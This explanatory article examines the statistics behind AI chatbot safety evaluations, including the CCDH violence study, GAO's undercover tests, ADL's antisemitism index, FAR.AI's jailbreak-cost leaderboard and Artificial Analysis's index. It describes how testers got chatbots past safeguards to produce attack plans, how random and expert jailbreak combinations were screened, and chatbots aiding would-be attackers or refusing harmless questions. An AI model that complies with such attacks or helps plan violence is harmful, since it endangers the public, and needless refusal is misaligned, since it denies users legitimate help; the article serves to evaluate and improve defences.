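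ChatGPT is fairly close to that cut-off. If its 72 responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of assistance would run from about 50% to 72%. The real uncertainty is larger, since responses within one scenario tend to resemble each other. The study is therefore good evidence that Perplexity and Meta AI performed badly in these scenarios and Claude performed well, but weaker evidence of how the chatbots in between rank. Gizmodo also thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still alarming.

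### What counts as help

OpenAI called the study flawed and misleading. The most debatable part is probably the meaning of "assistance". According to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), the chatbots' detailed advice included politicians' office addresses, which anyone can look up. A strict coder would count an address as help with an assassination, while a lenient one would count it only if the chatbot had added something the user couldn't easily have found elsewhere. The lenient rule would presumably lower most chatbots' assistance rates, and might lower some much more than others. Perplexity, for example, is largely a web search tool, so it mostly provides public information.

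The strict rule is still reasonable for this study, because the researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user has already revealed. A person who gave the same address to a boy who had just talked about killing the politician would have made a serious mistake, even if the address was easy to find. The result therefore measures how well chatbots respond to warning signs, not how much more dangerous they make an attacker.

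The coders also had to judge tone. According to the report's summary, Character.AI was the only chatbot that explicitly encouraged violence. But CCDH also reports that DeepSeek wished a would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which many readers would call encouragement. Perhaps the coders took it as a thoughtless pleasantry at the end of an answer. Either reading is defensible, so a study like this is more convincing if two people code each reply separately and report how often they agreed.

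Some replies neither help nor refuse. Gizmodo reports that 76% of responses to the American accounts helped and 20% refused, which leaves about 4% that did neither. The failure rate is 76% if only help counts as a failure, and 80% if everything short of a refusal does. The difference is small here, but it could be larger for a chatbot that often changes the subject or returns an error.

Since every persona was a would-be attacker, the study could not measure false positives, and a chatbot that refused everything would have ranked first. The researchers could have added matching conversations in which the same boy asks similar questions for an innocent purpose, such as writing a school essay about gun laws. The difference between the two refusal rates (Youden's *J* again) would show how much the chatbot was responding to the warning signs.

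The scores also describe products as they were in late 2025. Several companies reported fixes after the study, and all the large ones have since released new models.

### Four government tests with the names removed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and has long used undercover investigators. In 2026 it used this method to test chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four platforms it tested produced feasible information for an attack.

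According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO used usage statistics from April 2026 to select the four most popular platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It then randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about an attack with an improvised explosive device and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO also gave each platform a random letter from A to D and published the results under those letters.

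The investigators' prompts set off safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO also checked whether the plans would work, which the CCDH researchers' two codes don't cover. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that GAO's investigators consulted experts and visited sites, and that they found some errors but still judged the plans viable. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms combined it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This partly answers the objection that chatbots only repeat public facts, since combining those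 facts also helps an attacker.

A buyer can't use the tests to determine which platform is safest. The most obvious reason is that GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which result. It also redacted specific results and model details to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). But even with the names, a buyer couldn't rank the platforms, because all four failed. Both platforms faced the same scenario in only two of the six possible pairs. If the platforms given the explosives scenario had resisted longer than the others, they might have had better filters, or every vendor might be stricter about explosives.

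Random assignment doesn't solve this problem when each platform is tested only once. It prevents investigators from giving an easier scenario to a platform they favour, but it would even out other differences only in a large experiment.

A single test is also weak evidence of how often a platform would fail. If a platform's safeguards fail in a fixed share of attempts like GAO's, one failure in one attempt is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any share from about 5% to 100%. GAO could have seen both platforms fail even if Platform A fails nearly every time and Platform B only once in ten.

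Taken together, the four failures suggest that a skilled and persistent tester could get past the leading platforms' safeguards fairly often in spring 2026. If the platforms' average failure rate were below about 47%, and the tests were independent, four failures out of four would happen less than 5% of the time. However, the results contain almost no information about how the vendors differ.

GAO has traditionally used undercover work for roughly that purpose. *Investigative Operations*, its 2007 account of the method, says that covert tests give Congress evidence of how agencies perform under "live" conditions. In one earlier test, investigators with counterfeit documents carried radioactive material across both the northern and southern US borders. The test showed that checks at both borders could fail, but not which border was better guarded.

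After such an operation, GAO normally briefs the organisation it tested and may suggest remedies. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with AI companies that asked for them. But Anthropic wrote in a letter included in the report that it could not verify the findings, though it did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Neither response contradicts the finding that the safeguards failed, but Google's point is a fair reason for caution about applying that finding to newer models.

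### A score out of 100 for countering antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held far more conversations for the AI Index it published in January 2026. It assessed ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama, a family of models that Meta lets people download. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers held 4,181 chats with each model (about 25,000 in total). Both people and AI systems evaluated the responses.

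The index measures how well a model identifies and counters hateful ideas, which is more than most safety filters are meant to do. A chatbot that accurately summarises a hateful document has followed the user's instructions and may not have broken any rules, but it hasn't countered the document's ideas.

ADL divided the subject into 37 sub-categories. Its index separates "anti-Jewish" from "anti-Zionist" ideas and has a further part on extremism (Jewish Insider, 2026). The researchers also varied the form of the conversation, using survey questions, open-ended questions, conversations with several steps, document summaries, and image interpretation (Ground News, *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*). ADL then combined the results into an "overall performance model" (Swindle, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*) with a score from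 0 to 100.

Claude came first with 80, and Grok came last with 21. Each model had more than 4,000 chats, so the 59-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and few reasonable changes to the scoring would close it. Grok's results still varied widely. It detected bias at high rates when the prompts were survey questions, but it scored zero on some other parts of the index. A tester who used only survey questions, which are the easiest kind to score, would have rated Grok much higher.

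ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama fall between the two, and their order depends more on ADL's choices. The models were generally better at refuting old tropes about Jews, such as the claim that they control the media, than at countering anti-Zionist or extremist ideas, and they did worst on extremism. Two models with similar totals can therefore have different weaknesses. The invented scores below show how category weights can determine which of them ranks higher.

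| Model | Anti-Jewish | Anti-Zionist | Extremist | Overall, equal weights | Overall, extremism counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Q | 55 | 45 | 44 | 48 | 47 |

Model P is ahead of Model Q if the three categories count equally, but behind if extremism counts for half of the total. A platform worried about recruitment by extremist groups should prefer Q regardless of the overall ranking.

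The anti-Zionist category is also difficult because people disagree about which criticisms of Zionism are antisemitic. A model that presents such a criticism as one side of a political dispute may score lower with ADL's evaluators than with evaluators who define antisemitism differently. Collecting more chats can't settle that disagreement. Readers who don't share ADL's definitions can still use the scores for the other categories.

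Small differences between models can also be due to chance. If the overall score were a plain average of chats marked from 0 to 100, ADL's particular selection of chats could produce a gap of up to about two points between two models. In a single sub-category, with an average of about 113 chats per model, the gap could be up to about 13 points. The index is therefore much better at separating models overall than at showing which one handles a particular conspiracy theory best.

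## Measuring how well rival filters resist deliberate attack

Plain requests for dangerous help now reveal little difference between the leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 such requests to four flagship models, ten times each, and counted a failure if any of the ten replies gave real help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on one request each, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 failed on 15.

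The models differ much more when someone deliberately tries to get past their safeguards. Timm and colleagues, who ran the test for FAR.AI, measure this difference by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably. Artificial Analysis instead combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score. The dollar figure is more useful for judging how much the safeguards hinder attackers, and the combined score is more useful for choosing a product, but both depend heavily on the testers' choices.

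### 1,500 attacks in three stages

The 360 requests, or goals, are split evenly across five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions that mention no motive but have little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. A filter that reacts only to hostile wording would therefore miss about half the goals.

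The attacks combined publicly known ways of disguising a harmful request or persuading a model to accept it. FAR.AI divided these methods into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand, favouring blocks that tend to work but not tailoring the combinations to any one model.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every goal and all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. FAR.AI saved money by screening the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

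| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes only 240,000 prompts and eliminates most of the weak attacks. An attack that works on 30% of goals has about a 19% chance of passing, while one that works on 80% has about a 99% chance. The screening therefore eliminates few attacks that would have qualified later.

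FAR.AI calls an attack that passes the last stage a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can reuse it for most harmful requests in that domain. Under the 75% threshold, an attack that works on 53 of the 72 goals doesn't count at all, though a criminal would probably find it useful. FAR.AI may also have undercounted universal jailbreaks, since its automated judge missed about a quarter of the successes that human checkers identified.

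### Two models broke and two held

The table counts the attacks that became universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

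The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. On Grok, 6.3% of random attacks succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Gemini therefore looks 3.5 times as resistant as Grok to random attacks, but less than twice as resistant to an expert who knows what usually works.

However, the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random search is therefore a good guide to where a model's safeguards are weak, but it badly understates how easily a skilled person could exploit those weaknesses.

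The vendors' previous models gave similar results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every other domain. At least for these vendors, a model's maker was a better guide to its jailbreak resistance than whether it was the latest version.

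### From a count to a price

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

A cost calculated this way depends partly on what the vendor charges. Universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common for Grok as for Gemini, but breaking Gemini cost 4.8 times as much. The second ratio is larger because the same attacks cost more to run on Gemini. If Google doubled its fees, the measured cost of breaking Gemini would double too, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

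The price also leaves out labour and tools. To find a jailbreak for $58, an attacker would need FAR.AI's toolkit or a similar one of their own. FAR.AI presents the dollar figures as a measure of relative difficulty, not a market price. Working time is another measure. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system.

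Finding an attack on Grok that works in at least one domain costs $58 on average, and no attack on Grok 4.5 reached the 75% threshold in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is less accurate than its technical report and wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain.

The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. The price for a single domain can be lower than the overall price because an attack that works in several domains counts only once overall. Suppose testing costs $100 in each of five domains, and the same ten attacks work in all of them. The price is then $10 in each domain but $50 overall.

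Simple division has another weakness, which is that it treats ten variations on one trick as ten separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who wants just one reliable attack. This attacker tries each candidate on eight goals, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on 103. That is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with the usual allowances for error. The expected cost is:

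cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the price of one request, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the quick check, and *N* is the number of candidates. *W* is roughly the number that would pass both checks. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if they share building blocks.

As an invented example, suppose a request costs $0.10, 200 of 1,000 candidates pass the quick check, 50 would pass both, and *R* is 2. The attacker makes an average of 27 requests per candidate and tries 40 candidates, which costs $108 in total.

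The next table compares the simple division with this model and with a version in which the attacker skips the quick check. The last two rows give the range across domains, leaving out biology, where no random attack succeeded.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by jailbreaks found, all domains | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who runs a quick check first | $102–206 | $307–581 |
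| Attacker who fully tests every candidate | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in every row. The order of the AI models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their attacker model, including the 75% threshold. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by simple division, but in the attacker model it is the most expensive to break of Grok's four breakable domains. This may be because many of the successful cyber attacks closely resembled each other or only just passed the threshold.

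### Why $14,000 is a lower bound

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT, so it couldn't divide by the number found and used a statistical rule instead. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a tester would still see 1,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000, and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 attacks on average. FAR.AI's cost model converts this minimum into about $14,200.

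The $14,200 figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched, not on how strong the safeguards are. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 attacks without success, the same method would have given about $28,000 for the same models. The real cost could be slightly above $14,200 or a thousand times higher, or FAR.AI's pool may contain no attack that works.

The $14,200 figure can't be used to rank Claude against GPT, because FAR.AI gives it for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini.

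The bound applies to the average cost, so some attackers would spend much less. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 tries. The bound also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's building blocks, and another method could be far cheaper.

FAR.AI's headline claim that prices vary "over a hundredfold" comes from comparing Grok's simple average of $58 with a lower bound from the more detailed method. When matching rows of the table are compared, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 69-fold if the attacker runs a quick check first and at least 15-fold otherwise. Using the simple method throughout would also give a smaller gap than the headline. If FAR.AI had spent $5,000 on Claude, as it did on Gemini, and found nothing, the lower bound would be a third of that, or about $1,700. The evidence is strong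 that Claude and GPT are much harder to break than Grok, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Strong in biology, weaker elsewhere

Filters that block a request before the model answers seem to explain part of the pattern. Timm and colleagues recorded how often this happened to plain requests, with no attack. The table lists these rates beside the prices from the attacker model with a quick check, and shows both rates where the two kinds of goal gave different ones.

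| Domain | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost to break | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% and 83% | Over $14,200 | 97% and 100% | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 3% and 0% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% and 8% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

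Both vendors blocked most biological requests at this early stage, and biology was the only domain where random search failed against both. Claude Fable 5 resisted attack in every domain and blocked every plain request.

Early blocking only partly explains how well a model resists attack. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked hardly any chemical requests and few explosives requests early, yet no attack succeeded in either domain. Its other layers, such as the model's own training or checks on its answers, must have stopped them. Grok blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to attack.

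In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives two explanations for the filters' strength in biology. The first is that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take roughly a year to mature. The second is that harmful and harmless requests are easier to separate in biology than in chemistry, where treaties openly name the weapons agents and much of the manufacturing knowledge has ordinary uses. The first explanation is encouraging because it implies that Google and SpaceXAI could extend the protection they already have.

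Without an attack, all four models refused every request that stated a harmful purpose, according to the interview. But attacks got these requests answered almost as easily as the technical ones. Developers may see little point in strengthening this protection, because an attacker can leave the purpose out. Gleave thinks the protection could matter more in long projects, where a harmful purpose is harder to hide.

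### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's replies, because each one requires a separate and expensive search. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks are especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it takes weeks. Claude and GPT's perfect results therefore show only that they resist common attacks.

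Claude Fable 5 had failed in a different way a month earlier. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access to the model after Amazon researchers got it to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The security company F5 (2026) reports that Anthropic called this jailbreak narrow and non-universal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the model returned on 1 July with the jailbreak addressed. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. Even if the flaw had remained, an attack that works on only a few requests wouldn't have reached the 75% threshold, so a government worried about a single dangerous answer may need a stricter test.

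The models' settings differed in several ways, although the announcement describes the conditions as identical. Gemini and Grok used their highest reasoning setting throughout, while Claude and GPT used a medium setting in the first stage. Timm and colleagues argue that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage. The limit on answer length also varied, from about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini to 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for Claude and GPT. A short limit could cut off harmful content and make Gemini look safer, but at most 0.1% of answers seem to have reached it. Neither difference could plausibly explain why Claude and GPT resisted the attacks while Gemini and Grok failed.

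A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Its judge assessed whether each answer complied, addressed the attacker's goal and included at least half of the expected harmful content. FAR.AI compiled its lists of expected content from the answers of another model whose safeguards had been broken, so an answer could match the list and still be wrong.

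How much this matters depends on whether jailbreaks make models less competent. Researchers at ETH Zurich found accuracy losses of up to 92% in one experiment, but researchers at Anthropic later found almost no loss in newer models, so Grok's and Gemini's answers were probably not all nonsense. Still, the count measures how often the safeguards failed, not how much the answers would help an attacker. GAO did check that in its much smaller test.

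Version 1 of the leaderboard also excludes models that anyone can download. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests all the leading ones and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI argues that the weakest model an attacker can reach matters most, and that model is probably missing from the ranking.

FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have done as well as Claude. Claude answers most questions, but its safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to an older model.

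### One score for refusing and answering

Artificial Analysis tries to account for that drawback in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations. The company adapted four from public collections: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. It wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't score well by answering questions about cooking and refusing everything about chemistry. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with the first share counting for more.

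The size of the weight can determine which model wins. In the invented example below, Model R is cautious and Model S is more helpful.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score, refusals count for 1/2 | Score, refusals count for 2/3 | Score, refusals count for 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| S | 88% | 92% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
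| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

Model S wins clearly with equal weights and narrowly when refusals count for two-thirds, but Model R wins when they count for three-quarters. The models tie when the weight on refusals is about 0.69. If one model leads by *a* points on refusing and the other by *b* points on answering, they tie when the weight on refusals is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Readers can use this formula to check whether a slightly different weight would change a close ranking.

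Equal weights would rank models in the same order as Youden's *J*, because both add the two rates. A weight of three-quarters on refusing harmful requests makes one point of those refusals worth three points of answers to harmless requests. That may be reasonable for requests about nerve agents, but not for a homework helper. It also gives a respectable-looking score of 75 out of 100 to a model that nobody could use because it refuses everything.

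Artificial Analysis made it easier to set a weight by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. Industry partners said which harms concerned them most. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the accompanying list of risks, so companies that make models had some influence on what the index might cover.

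Unlike closed models, downloadable ones run without added filters in this index, so they probably refuse fewer harmful requests. But they may also answer more harmless ones, since no separate filter can block those by mistake. The net effect on a downloadable model's overall score therefore depends partly on the weight the index gives each measure.

### Choosing between a price and a score

A government that wants to know how easily criminals could misuse a model will learn more from FAR.AI's price than from a composite score. Gemini refused 359 of the 360 plain requests, yet nearly half of the expert's attacks became universal jailbreaks. A composite that includes many plain requests raises a model's score for refusals that a moderately skilled attacker could overcome. Artificial Analysis includes an adversarial test, but it is one of five evaluations, so a good average on the other four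 could partly hide a poor result on it.

A company choosing a chatbot for its customers will usually care more about the balance that Artificial Analysis measures. It would do best to look at the refusal and answer rates separately and decide how much weight to give each. If its product is open to the public, it should also check the adversarial result on its own.

Other testers agree on which models are most and least resistant. When F5 added these models to its security index in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. It is harder to rank two models that both resist most attacks, and FAR.AI's lower bound doesn't help with that.

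MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's results with and without an attack. In an MLCommons trial that withheld vendors' names, 35 of 39 systems received a lower rating under attack, and none did better. The gap can mislead on its own. A system whose safety score falls from 99 to 80 under attack has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 60 to 55 has a gap of 5 points, even though the second system is less safe with or without an attack.

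Gray Swan publishes the chance that an attack succeeds in a single attempt, and strong models differ on this measure. Its results also cover newer models than FAR.AI's July test did.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking Astra, and about 12 for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. A single success is also much less useful to an attacker than a method that works on most requests. All three models were slightly easier to break on biological requests than on chemical ones, the reverse of what FAR.AI found for Grok and Gemini. The two tests used different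 models, attacks and definitions of success, so the reversal doesn't show that protection in biology has become worse.

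## Whether two vendors' scores measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence from attack success rates often doesn't support the conclusion that one chatbot is less safe than another. Suppose an attack works on 40% of harmful requests against one chatbot and on 20% against another. For the comparison to be valid, the paper argues, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

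Published rankings of AI vendors rarely fully meet both conditions, so small gaps between vendors mean little. Large gaps are more reliable. Three testers using different methods all ranked Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and the maker of Grok at resisting harmful requests, though they disagreed about the order within each pair.

### One try or 392

Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity a score is supposed to estimate. The share of patients alive after two years on a new drug and the share alive after three years on an old one are both survival rates, but they have different estimands, so they aren't directly comparable, however large the trials.

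What an attack's success rate measures depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, what the attacker can see and do, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal. Published comparisons often get the last of these wrong. In one study, researchers reported that their new attack worked on 89% of goals against Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, while an established attack worked on 31%. But they collected 392 answers for each goal with the new attack and judged the most promising one, while they collected only one answer for each goal with the established attack.

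If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The table shows how quickly the chance of at least one harmful answer rises with repeated tries, under the same assumption of independence.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
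| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 100% |

The gap between two filters' scores depends on how many times the attacker tries each request. If one filter fails on 1% of tries and another on 5%, their chances of having failed at least once are 4 points apart after one try, about 30 points apart after ten and only 2 points apart after 392. The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Filter C always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80, while Filter D has a 1% chance of answering any of them on each try. Filter C fails on 20% of requests however many tries the attacker makes, while Filter D fails on 1% after one try and 98% after 392. Filter D is therefore safer only against attackers who give up quickly.

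Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's apparent success comes from repetition. They sent Llama 2 a set of 160 plain requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and their judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 elaborate jailbreaks on the same model and also counted the best of about 50 tries. The most successful jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreaks' success may have come from repeated tries.

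Current rankings also differ in how many tries they count per request. The test by Timm and colleagues allowed ten, so a model that complied once in every hundred tries would fail on about 10% of the plain requests. The same model would fail on 1% by Gray Swan's single-attempt measure.

### Harmless requests in the harmful set

Choosing the right quantity to estimate doesn't help if the test requests don't represent it. The 160 requests came from the study of 17 jailbreaks, where they were written to break the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any attack, the models in that study "failed" on 31% to 52% of the requests. In some categories, including adult content, the figure was 80% to 94%.

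These results are less alarming given what the requests asked for. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about politics with OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two others clearly would not have, and the remaining seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden.

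Labeling harmless requests as harmful favors filters that refuse too much. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests in a "harmful" set are really harmless. A filter that makes no mistakes refuses 80 and is marked wrong on the other 20, so it ranks below one that refuses everything.

### Filters that follow different rules

Vendors also prohibit different things, so a request can break one vendor's rules and not another's. In the invented example below, a tester sends 80 requests about weapons and 20 for political campaign material. Vendor V prohibits both kinds, while Vendor W prohibits only the weapons requests.

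| Vendor | Weapons requests refused (of 80) | Campaign requests refused (of 20) | Score if both count as harmful | Score by the vendor's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 76 | 18 | 94% | 94% |
| W | 76 | 0 | 76% | 95% |

The common standard counts campaign requests as harmful, so vendor W, which allows them, scores 18 points below vendor V, which blocks them. Yet the two filters enforce their own vendors' policies equally well. If the tester counted these requests as harmless, V would lose points for blocking them. Under either standard, one vendor scores lower because its filter enforces that vendor's policy.

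Scoring each vendor by its own rules would let a vendor improve its score by permitting more. The rules also change, and OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since the study of 17 jailbreaks. A customer who wants to know whether a filter works as advertised should still use the vendor's rules, but a government worried about nerve agents should use a common standard, since the danger is the same whether or not the vendor's policy mentions it.

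Two vendors' scores are easier to compare when a test covers only harms that every vendor prohibits, which is one advantage of the narrow scope that Artificial Analysis chose for its index. They are harder to compare on HELM Safety, the Stanford ranking by Kaiyom and colleagues, which covers violence and fraud but also discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Companies have more reason to set different rules for those last four.

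### Judges that err more on one vendor

The judge's mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share α of its goals. The judge correctly counts some of those successes, and the share it counts is the true-positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes, and the share of failures it counts is the false-positive rate (FPR). The real successes add TPR × α to the measured rate, and the failures add FPR × (1 − α). On average, therefore:

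measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates nevertheless differ, at 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following counts for 100 goals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
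| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge wrongly counts | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80 | 80 |

The judge is equally accurate for both systems, but its mistakes are mostly missed successes for System A and mostly false alarms for System B. The judge's overall accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

Researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that two judges often mistook one of its harmless ways of responding for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. They also published results for two newer Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

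A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works only if the error rates apply to the particular model and attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each.

### How strict FAR.AI's threshold really is

FAR.AI published enough about its judge to try the correction. People on its team labelled 600 answers, and Timm and colleagues compared the labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes, so its TPR was 76.4%. If the judge's errors were uniform, meaning the same for every model, domain and attack, the true rate behind the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak would be:

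(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.98

An attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. An attack that actually worked on 75% of goals would score about 58% and almost never qualify.

FAR.AI's figures for each domain suggest that the errors probably weren't uniform. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for each domain.

| Domain | Real successes missed | Failures wrongly counted | True rate needed to score 75% |
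|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | Over 100% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | Over 100% |

At these error rates, a perfect attack would score only about 73% on explosives and 67% on biology, and would qualify as universal only by luck. Yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives in both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an expert found ten for biology in Grok 4.3. The most likely explanation is that the judge misses fewer successes when an attack is very effective, perhaps because the answers are more blatant.

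For Gemini and Grok 4.3, FAR.AI sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had counted as successes and as failures. Of the 194 counted as successes, 188 were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 counted as failures. If those shares held for every attack, a measured success rate of 75% would mean a true rate of about 80%. The true threshold is therefore probably between 80% and 98%, which makes FAR.AI's test stricter than it looks.

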